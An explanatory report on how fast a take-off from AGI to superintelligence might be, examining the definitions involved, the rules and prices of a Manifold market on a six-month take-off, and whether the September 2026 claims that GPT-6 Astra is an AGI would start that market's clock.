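# Fast take-off from AGI to superintelligence within six months: how it is defined and forecast

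## AGI, superintelligence and the speed of take-off

In artificial intelligence, a take-off is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI). AGI is AI that matches humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of them. The speed of a take-off is how long the transition takes. Some writers expect days and others decades. A prediction market on Manifold, a website where users bet on the answers to questions, uses a six-month threshold. Any such figure depends on where AGI and superintelligence begin, and writers disagree about both.

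### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

AGI has no agreed threshold. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that there is no single "human level" to reach because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work. It adds that a machine's abilities can be uneven, with arithmetic far beyond any person's and abstract reasoning well below most people's. The essay therefore splits the term into three. Weak AGI performs tasks at about the level of an average person. Partial AGI performs most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy. Full AGI does essentially everything a human mind can do, at or above the level of top experts and without help. No one person meets the standard for full AGI, though a large group of top experts might collectively. Businesses have used cruder definitions. According to leaked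 documents, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word AGI. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from science to social skills and wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things no individual can. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

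Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters, and most later writers repeat this definition. The book also sets a higher bar, "strong superintelligence", which the forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), falls somewhere between the two, defining a superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

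These definitions lengthen or shorten the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Full AGI, with the pooled ability of many top experts, is already close to superintelligence as the DeepMind report defines it, whereas weak AGI is very far from strong superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version in mind, which lengthens the time they expect between AGI and radical superintelligence.

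A third term avoids comparing machines with minds at all. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effect: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a label for the AI it most cared about. Because that definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

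- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as both stood in 2016.
- It could itself be the driver, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system might therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, if it were good enough at a few important ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

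### Why the interval might be short

The argument for a short interval goes back to Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can. The modern version starts from the scarcity of human AI researchers. Once AI can do their work, a laboratory can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies help to build a more capable successor, which does the next round of research faster. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper estimate that a laboratory's workforce would grow 100,000-fold, and think that such AIs could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. In an essay for the website Edge, he would not say whether human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he thought the step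 from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker".

It is disputed how soon the loop becomes strong enough to matter. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives an example of feedback too weak to cause an explosion. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its own staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The guide argues that Bostrom needs either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover that is near, and that his chapter shows neither. It also cites an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects faster thinking to soon be held back by processes that thinking cannot speed up. Genewein and colleagues take self-improvement seriously as a route to superintelligence, but they add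 that growth in finite systems usually levels off into an S-curve as frictions build up. They say they do not know where this would happen for automated AI research, and they leave open timescales of both months and decades.

### How "fast" came to include months

In his book, Bostrom classifies take-offs by how long they last. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. A six-month take-off is therefore moderate on his scale. He cared about duration because it limits how people can respond. Decades would give governments time to react and researchers time to test each somewhat stronger system before building the next, while a few days would allow almost nothing. He also measures the time until strong superintelligence, so his intervals include more progress than those of a forecaster who stops at a lower threshold.

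Other writers were already using "fast" more loosely in the year the book came out. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord counted months, weeks or days as fast, and years or decades as slow. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this debate has taken place, defines a "hard" take-off as one lasting "minutes, days, or months". Both scales lack Bostrom's middle category, so they group months with shorter periods rather than with years and decades.

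Some introductions to the subject kept a stricter meaning of "fast". The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction based on Bostrom's book, reserved the word for "days or weeks". In its example of a moderate take-off, machines are less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. An online AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, limits "fast" to days or even hours and treats months or years as slow. A six-month take-off can therefore be fast, moderate or slow, depending on the source. Professional AI forecasters, though, now mostly use the looser sense, in which a take-off lasting months is fast. Cotra describes the classic fast view as AI becoming "unfathomably superhuman" within months of automating its own research. On the "slow" view she contrasts with it, the world still becomes unrecognisable in a matter of years. Her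 scale no longer includes Bostrom's decades and centuries, unless one counts the sceptics, and she suspects most of them expect no take-off at all.

### Speed is not discontinuity

"Fast" often also implies that progress will jump, but speed and jumps are separate ideas. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* borrows its definition of a jump, or discontinuity, from the researcher Katja Grace. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. A continuous take-off stays roughly on the line that past progress suggests, however steep that line becomes.

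A toy calculation in the *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how steep a take-off can be. An AI starts on 1 January, making a research breakthrough about every nine days. Each breakthrough speeds it up, so that the next wait is about a tenth shorter. The second comes around 18 January and the third around 25 January. By 20 March there is one a day, and late on 29 March one a second. No step is much bigger than the one before it, but the waits of 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on add up to only 90 days. This result depends entirely on the assumption that every breakthrough brings the same proportional gain for ever. If later discoveries are harder to make, the waits stop shrinking and the process takes longer.

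The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that smooth progress may even lead to advanced AI sooner than a sharp jump would. On a smooth path, middling AI systems are already speeding up research years before AGI, whereas a sharp jump implies that AI contributed little until late. The post attributes the confusion to the popularity of "slow take-off" as used by Paul Christiano, a researcher who defines the term through growth in world output, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

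Even whether progress counts as "smooth" depends on the baseline. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so the industrial revolution would look like a break from a trend line drawn through the 1700s, but it might look like one more acceleration in a series against the whole of economic history. Whether a six-month take-off would count as a discontinuity also depends on the baseline. Its length in months is easier to settle, provided that people agree on when it began and ended.

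### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question has to fix those dates in advance. It sets a deadline and names an end event, such as the first superintelligence, and often a start event, such as the first AGI. It also needs a resolution, when somebody applies the question's written rules to decide which answer was right. Vague terms that are harmless in an essay cause problems here, because people have staked money or reputation on the answer.

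*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the date of a milestone y as T(y) = inf{t ≥ 0 : x(t) ≥ y}, the earliest time at which AI capability x(t) reaches y. The length of the take-off is then T(ASI) − T(AGI). On a scale where 1 is the effective frontier, the paper places AGI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80. Without any self-improvement, its baseline curve takes four times as long to reach 0.80 as to reach 0.50. If AGI arrives in 2050, 24 years after 2026, superintelligence follows in 2122 and the take-off lasts 72 years. The paper offers this timescale as an illustration, not a forecast. The length of the take-off depends on both the shape of the curve and the position of the thresholds, so lowering the superintelligence threshold shortens the take-off even if AI progress is unchanged.

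When superintelligence will arrive is a separate question from how long after AGI it will arrive. A forecaster can, for example, expect superintelligence to come late but soon after AGI. The gap can be measured only if both events happen, so forecasters tend to give the odds of a fast take-off on the condition that AGI arrives. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson gives about a 25 per cent chance of a take-off of under a year, on his own measure, if AGI happens by 2100.

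Subtracting a forecaster's median date for AGI from their median date for superintelligence does not necessarily give their median estimate of the time between the two. For example, a forecaster might think three scenarios equally likely: AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040, AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031, or AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046. The median dates are 2030 for AGI and 2040 for superintelligence, which are ten years apart. But the median gap is one year, because the gap is one year in two of the three scenarios.

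The choice of end event also determines where to look for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates take-off, or how quickly capabilities improve, from diffusion, or how quickly those capabilities change the economy. Those who expect a gradual take-off generally think the two will move together. Those who expect a rapid one argue that diffusion could lag, with most of the gains happening inside laboratories before the public sees a product. In Cotra's sketch of the fast view, for example, software improves rapidly for months while physical technology hardly improves, and the inventions come only afterwards. In that scenario, take-off could last a few months if measured to the arrival of a capability, but would last longer if measured to visible change. The Manifold market requires both the capability and the visible change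 within its six months.

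## The prediction market that asks for a take-off within six months

A user called Nim created the Manifold market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* Nim summarises a fast take-off in one line as "AGI to ASI + transformative change in a span of 6 months". Traders bet in mana, a play currency that they cannot exchange for cash, and each share in a correct answer pays one mana. If a share costs 0.20 mana, traders are in effect giving that answer a 20 per cent chance.

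### The rules

Nim sets two conditions, both of which must be met within six months of the first AGI. First, somebody must create an ASI, and an AGI that is itself an ASI meets this condition immediately. Second, that ASI or another one must be "directly responsible" for significant and disruptive social, political or environmental change. If an ASI appears four months after the first AGI, for example, only two months remain for it to cause such change. Nim's definition is harder to meet than most definitions of take-off speed, which require only superintelligence.

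Nim gives these examples of disruptive change:

- fast deployment of new renewable energy technology, or the invention of fusion power or something equally disruptive
- big advances in medicine or nanotechnology
- answers to old problems in mathematics or physics, to which the AGI or ASI contributed
- major economic disruption, such as mass layoffs or the automation of large parts of some companies or fields

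Other kinds of change can count too, and "only one or two things" from the list would be enough. Any such change must be attributable to "an AGI or ASI".

### When the clock starts

An AI counts as an AGI if the "general consensus among experts" is that it meets their criteria. Nim does not say which experts, or how many of them must agree. The experts also do not have to share a standard, so two of them could date the first AGI years apart.

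The six months start when somebody creates the AGI, but they could be over before most experts agree that it was an AGI. Experts might also revise the date. Suppose that a company releases one model in January and a better one in September, and that an ASI follows in December. If experts regard the September model as the first AGI, the ASI took three months. If they later decide that the January model already qualified, the ASI took eleven months, which is too long to count as a fast take-off.

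Nim requires only that a system exist, so an AGI kept secret inside a laboratory would start the six-month period. Outside experts could hardly judge a system they had never seen, and if the company released it eight months later, they would have to work out when it first qualified. RemNi's Manifold market, *Will we get ASI before 2031?*, instead counts a system only if somebody creates it and announces it publicly before the deadline.

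### What counts as an ASI

Nim does not define ASI, or even appeal to experts on it, so traders have to choose their own definition. The six-month deadline is far harder to meet under some definitions than under others. RemNi's market on Manifold, by contrast, uses a definition close to Bostrom's from 1998.

No one is assigned to judge whether an ASI exists, so by default the decision falls to Nim. According to Manifold's FAQ, a market's creator resolves it and may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that prove too vague. Nim did not change the wording of the market's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. If Nim stopped using the site, moderators would first try to get in touch. If that failed, Manifold's instructions would allow three moderators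 to resolve an unclear market if they all agreed on how to interpret it. If they disagreed, they would cancel the market and traders would get their mana back.

Traders can disagree about what ASI means even when a market has a written definition, as happened with RemNi's markets. RemNi wrote a long series of markets on AGI and ASI and then deleted the account. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator who was betting heavily against early AGI asked traders how to decide the AGI markets now. One proposal was to copy a market based on a hard Turing test, in which judges question hidden humans and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. Several traders answered that such a test had little to do with AGI, and one pointed out that RemNi had also required a system to learn quickly and from experience. The moderator thought the ASI markets would be easier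 to decide, since ASI meant "incomprehensible machine gods" and people would know it when they saw it. A trader replied that this was very clearly not RemNi's definition.

More detailed rules don't fully solve the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agreed that most Manifold markets are too ambiguous, but thought the trouble was "really complexity". Precise rules need a measurable test, and a system can pass the test without being the kind of system the question was about. Traders made roughly this complaint about the Turing test.

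### How much has to change

Nim's examples set a much lower bar than the phrase "significant and disruptive social, political, or environmental change" suggests. Events of late 2026 show how low that bar is, at least in mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checkers the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

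If experts agreed that Claude was an AGI, the proof alone would match one of Nim's examples. The proof is remarkable, but it is hard to call it a social, political or environmental change. A trader could still reasonably argue that it counts, since one item from the list is enough. The trader would also have to show that an ASI, rather than Alpöge, was "directly responsible", although the example itself requires only a contribution.

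It is also hard to decide how many layoffs count as "mass" and who or what caused them. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That could count as mass layoffs, but Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that the firm's total for the first eleven months of the year was 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. Nim gives no baseline for choosing between the two comparisons.

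Employers blamed AI for 28 per cent of the November cuts, or about 21,000 jobs, and market and economic conditions for a third. These are the companies' own explanations, and in October Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) had reported that labour data did not support such claims. Even a company that did replace staff with AI would satisfy Nim only if that AI was an AGI or ASI. If a firm used an ASI to plan its reorganisation and much weaker software to do the work, Nim would have to decide which of them caused the layoffs.

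The energy examples have a different problem, which is construction time. Even if an ASI designed a working fusion reactor in its first week, people would still have to build it, as they would most renewable energy projects. Medicine is less clear, because Nim does not say whether a promising molecule counts as a significant advance or whether patients must benefit first. Within six months, a mathematical proof or a round of layoffs is much more likely to meet the condition than a new power station.

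The market's criteria are also inconsistent about which AI must cause the change. The second condition requires an ASI, but the closing line and the example about mathematics and physics allow either an AGI or an ASI. Suppose the first AGI appears in January and leads to mass layoffs in March, and an ASI appears in June but does nothing of note by the end of July. This would not be a fast take-off under the second condition, but it might be under the closing line.

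The stricter reading seems closer to Nim's intention, because the second condition is part of the definition and the closing line only adds a requirement to it. But under that reading, the words "an AGI or" have no effect.

### The five answers

Traders can bet on "Before 2025", "Before 2026", "Before 2027", "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never". The first four overlap, so a fast take-off in 2026 would make both "Before 2027" and "Before 2030" correct.

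Read literally, the answers "Before 2030" and "After 2030" leave out 2030 itself. The first ends on 31 December 2029 and the second begins on 1 January 2031, so a fast take-off in June 2030 fits neither. Nim probably meant the last answer to include 2030, but a trader who relied on the literal wording could fairly complain.

"After 2030 / Never" also covers different futures. It would be correct if a fast take-off happened in 2035, if AGI arrived in 2028 and superintelligence three years later, or if nobody ever built an AGI. A high price for it therefore does not mean that traders expect slow progress in AI. Combining these outcomes lets Nim settle the answer at the start of 2031 if no fast take-off has happened by then, whereas nobody could wait long enough to establish "never" on its own.

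The outcome could be settled much sooner, because only the first AGI counts. If six months pass after that without an ASI, a fast take-off is no longer possible under these rules, even if another laboratory later goes from its own first AGI to a superintelligence in a week.

### Four invented timelines

The following dates are invented. In each case, assume that experts agree on the first AGI and that nobody disputes the ASI.

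| Timeline | First AGI | ASI | Disruptive change | Window closes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in time | 1 February 2028 | 15 May 2028 | 10 July 2028 | 1 August 2028 | Before 2030 |
| Change too late | 1 March 2028 | 20 July 2028 | 12 October 2028 | 1 September 2028 | After 2030 / Never |
| First AGI is an ASI | 1 June 2029 | 1 June 2029 | 15 September 2029 | 1 December 2029 | Before 2030 |
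| Window crosses into 2030 | 1 October 2029 | 15 December 2029 | 20 February 2030 | 1 April 2030 | Unclear |

In the first timeline, insurers use the ASI to automate most of their claims handling by July. Both conditions are met three weeks before the deadline, and only the answer "Before 2030" is correct.

In the second, the ASI arrives in month five. Companies spend the late summer testing it and begin mass layoffs in October, month eight. The change comes twelve weeks after the ASI, but that is too late because the six months began in March. Most people living through that year would probably call it a fast take-off. Solving a single physics problem in August could also reverse the result, because Nim's examples require so little.

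The third timeline could happen because AI abilities are uneven. A system might be far beyond any human at most tasks but have one or two weaknesses that keep experts from calling it an AGI. When its developers fix those weaknesses, it becomes an AGI and an ASI on the same day, which leaves the full six months for the change. However, if the company withheld the system until January 2030, the market would not count even this as a fast take-off.

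The fourth timeline meets both conditions, but Nim never says which event sets the date of the take-off. If it is the creation of the AGI or the ASI, "Before 2030" is correct. If it is the moment when both conditions are met, the take-off happens in February 2030, and the correct answer is either "After 2030 / Never", read loosely enough to include 2030 itself, or none of the five. The problem can arise for any AGI created after 1 July 2029, because its window ends in 2030.

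### The prices

Copies of the page from two dates give the following prices:

| | 2 March 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Before 2026 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 42% | 20% |
| After 2030 / Never | 76% | 84% |
| Traders | 16 | 20 |
| Mana traded | 1,024 | about 1,700 |

The price of "Before 2030" on Manifold fell by more than half between the two dates, but traders exchanged only about 700 mana across all five answers, less than the 1,000 mana a new user gets free. The later prices also predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived.

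The prices are inconsistent as probabilities. "Before 2030" and "After 2030 / Never" cannot both be correct, yet they add up to 118 per cent in the first column and 104 per cent in the second. In February 2026, "Before 2025" cost slightly more than "Before 2026", although any take-off before 2025 is also before 2026. Manifold lets creators choose whether the answers to a multiple-choice question must total 100 per cent. Nim's answers overlap, so each is priced separately. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a post by a Manifold user, describes such markets as multiple choice with the "auto-balancing" turned off. Only traders can make the prices in these markets consistent.

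The price of 42 per cent looks even odder beside RemNi's markets, where Manifold users in April 2025 gave ASI a 24 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. A fast take-off before 2030 requires both ASI and disruptive change by then, so it should be less likely than ASI alone. Traders in Nim's market may have had a weaker or unannounced ASI in mind, but a few careless bets would explain the difference just as well.

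### The probability in three parts

A more careful estimate can start from the separate things that must happen. For a fast take-off with its whole window before 2030:

P(fast take-off) = P(A) × P(S given A) × P(C given A and S)

A means that the first AGI appears by 1 July 2029, S means that an ASI follows within six months, and C means that an ASI causes disruptive change within the same six months. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events.

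Take 50 per cent for A, 30 per cent for S and 80 per cent for C. These numbers are illustrative, though the first is in line with RemNi's markets of April 2025, which gave AGI a 48 per cent chance before 2029 and 60 per cent before 2030. The result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. The other 88 per cent consists of:

- 50 per cent in which AGI comes after 1 July 2029 or never
- 35 per cent in which AGI comes in time but an ASI takes longer than six months
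- 3 per cent in which the ASI comes in time but the change does not

The first group still includes some fast take-offs, a few of which start before the new year and end after it, as in the fourth timeline, but the second group includes none, no matter how soon AGI arrives.

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the probability that a price implies. With A at 50 per cent and C at 80 per cent, a price of 20 per cent implies a 50 per cent chance that an ASI follows the first AGI within six months. A price of 42 per cent would imply a 105 per cent chance, which is impossible. Anyone who thought 42 per cent was right would have to expect AGI sooner or be more confident of the disruption.

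S is the hardest of the three to estimate. RemNi's AGI prices passed 50 per cent for a date in 2029, and the ASI prices reached 50 per cent only for the end of 2033, almost five years later. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, one trader asked why the gap should be so long when an AGI could automate AI research and get to ASI in a year. Another replied that shortages of computing power or energy might slow progress, but also thought five years was too long for a median. The difference between two median dates is not the same as the median gap, and none of these prices gives the chance of a gap under six months.

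C depends heavily on how Nim would read the examples. If one mathematical proof is enough, C might be 95 per cent, and the total rises from 12 to about 14 per cent. If society has to change visibly, C might be 40 per cent, and the total falls to 6 per cent.

Raising the threshold for AGI lowers A and raises S. With a low threshold, AGI is likely to come early but is still far from superintelligence, so A might be 90 per cent and S only 10 per cent. If C is 80 per cent, the overall probability is about 7 per cent. With a high threshold, A might be 30 per cent and S 60 per cent, which gives about 14 per cent. An early date for AGI can therefore make a fast take-off less likely under Nim's rules. If experts agreed that the first AGI had appeared in September 2026, A would be 100 per cent, but the ASI and the disruption would both have to arrive by March 2027.

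## September 2026: would the claim that AGI had arrived start the clock?

In September 2026, two prominent technology executives said that AGI had arrived or probably had. If experts agreed with them, Nim's six-month period would already have started.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he ended with those words and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quoted his personal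 view that "we're there", but noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra an AGI.

Brockman was less definite about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch. He thought most people's threshold for AGI might fall at OpenAI's previous model, at Astra or at the next one. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

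"From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years," Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September. "AGI has arrived." PYMNTS quoted the post in *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, described that claim as hotly debated. Huang has a large financial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out.

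*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) says that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. But The Next Web reported that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", though that phrase is not a test. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase referred to, what the AI had to be smarter at, and which tools it could use.

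### How Astra measures up

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, published its evaluation on 10 September. It collected the results below. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, ran ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI reported most of the other scores.

| Test | Type of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
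| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a text-only command window | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |

In the Chinese magazine essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) interprets these scores as a divide between two kinds of work. Astra comes close to people or beats them when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but it still often fails at long processes with vague goals. How much that matters depends on the definition of AGI.

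**OpenAI's charter** defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's score of 41.4 per cent on office processes makes it hard to argue that it meets this definition. The score is not conclusive, because it comes without a score for office workers on the same tasks, and no benchmark covers most of the economy.

Autonomy is a further obstacle. Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Few employers would accept a 50 per cent failure rate on long assignments.

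Google DeepMind's researchers rate AI systems separately on the breadth of their abilities and on their performance, which has five levels. The second level, "competent", requires a system to match the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks. The lowest, "emerging", is low enough that the researchers applied it to the chatbots of 2023. Astra surely qualifies as some level of AGI on this scheme, but the market has to resolve to yes or no.

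In March 2026, DeepMind proposed comparing AI with ordinary people in more detail, across ten faculties including memory, attention, learning and social cognition. According to 虎嗅网, models at the time were better than most people at mathematics and factual memory, but worse at learning from new experience and reading social situations. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that most lacked good ones. Without such tests, nobody could assess Astra on all ten faculties.

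**The well-educated adult.** *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. An AI takes the tests that psychologists use to measure separate mental abilities in people, and its combined results give an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100 per cent. This would suit a prediction market well, because the market could use the date when a system first scored 100 per cent. However, nobody seems to have published a score for Astra, and high marks in mathematics don't show how well it would do on abilities that nobody has measured.

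ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently. The ARC-AGI-3 test covers part of this with small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra has two scores. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and required it to write down whatever it needed to remember. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a set-up that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories. The set-up mattered much more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "low", Astra scored 17.5 per cent on the standard set-up and 98.0 per cent on the other.

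With its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It expects a future AGI to solve the games on the standard set-up, where Astra missed more than a third of the available score. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that people rely on notebooks and software too, and the standard set-up does seem a harsh test of intelligence, since it discards the system's train of thought. But even the 99.9 per cent result covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can learn.

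### Do experts agree?

Some people outside OpenAI and Nvidia accept the claim, but under much weaker definitions of AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* divides AGI into four stages. In the stage the research firm thinks has begun, an AI works within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it is neither highly autonomous nor general.

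Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything. He regards generality as separate from the level of intelligence. He therefore agrees with Huang that AGI exists but disagrees about when it arrived.

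Many of the researchers whom journalists asked said no:

- Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.
- Rebecca Johnson said that the public evidence could not establish AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against.
- Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI popular, had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark.
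- Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.
- Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not there yet. He saw invention as the main gap.

Bach's objection is about how a system learns, so it would do little to persuade anyone who defines AGI by what a system can do. Walsh's test is also stricter than some definitions, since a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something a child finds easy. But Nim asks whether experts think the AI meets "their criteria", so each expert can apply their own.

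OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with each other. About a week before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI, and around the same time chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80 per cent of the way there, according to 虎嗅网.

This is not a general consensus. A handful of quotations can't replace a survey, which might find more support than the press coverage suggests. But a consensus would require far more support, and the supporters would also have to agree on which system came first.

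The debate continued in November, when Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reported that the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thought Yudkowsky could be right, but also that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof weakens Knoop's objection about invention, although it came from a different model. Mathematicians can't yet say how many new ideas the proof contains because it is so long and rough.

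### Four possible start dates

Suppose that experts do eventually agree on a first AGI. The end of the window depends on which system they choose:

| First AGI | Created | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| The agents behind Huang's claim in March | By 30 March 2026 | By 30 September 2026 |
| An internal version of Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By 1 February 2027 |
| Astra, dated from its launch | 3 September 2026 | 3 March 2027 |
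| The internal system that Altman expects | By 31 December 2026 | By 30 June 2027 |

If the clock started at Astra's launch, 93 of the window's 181 days had passed by 5 December 2026. If it started with the March agents, the window has already closed without an ASI, and "After 2030 / Never" is correct whatever happens next. That answer is also correct if experts agree with Agüera y Arcas and choose a language model from several years ago as the first AGI.

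Nim counts from the creation of an AGI, so even for Astra the launch is probably the wrong starting date. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version had solved ten open problems in mathematics, which 虎嗅网 lists among Astra's achievements. The difference could decide the market, because an ASI that appeared on 20 February 2027 would be within six months of 3 September but not of 1 August. The delay between creation and launch can also be much longer. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for six months after completing it. If GPT-4 had been the first AGI, the six months would have been almost over by the time the public could use it.

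The last row of the table comes from Altman's interview with *TIME*, in which he said that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects what he calls "powerful AI" at about the same time or in early 2027. If experts reject Astra and accept one of these systems, the market's six-month period would start with that system instead. Part of that period might pass before the public learned of the system.

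### If experts agree years later

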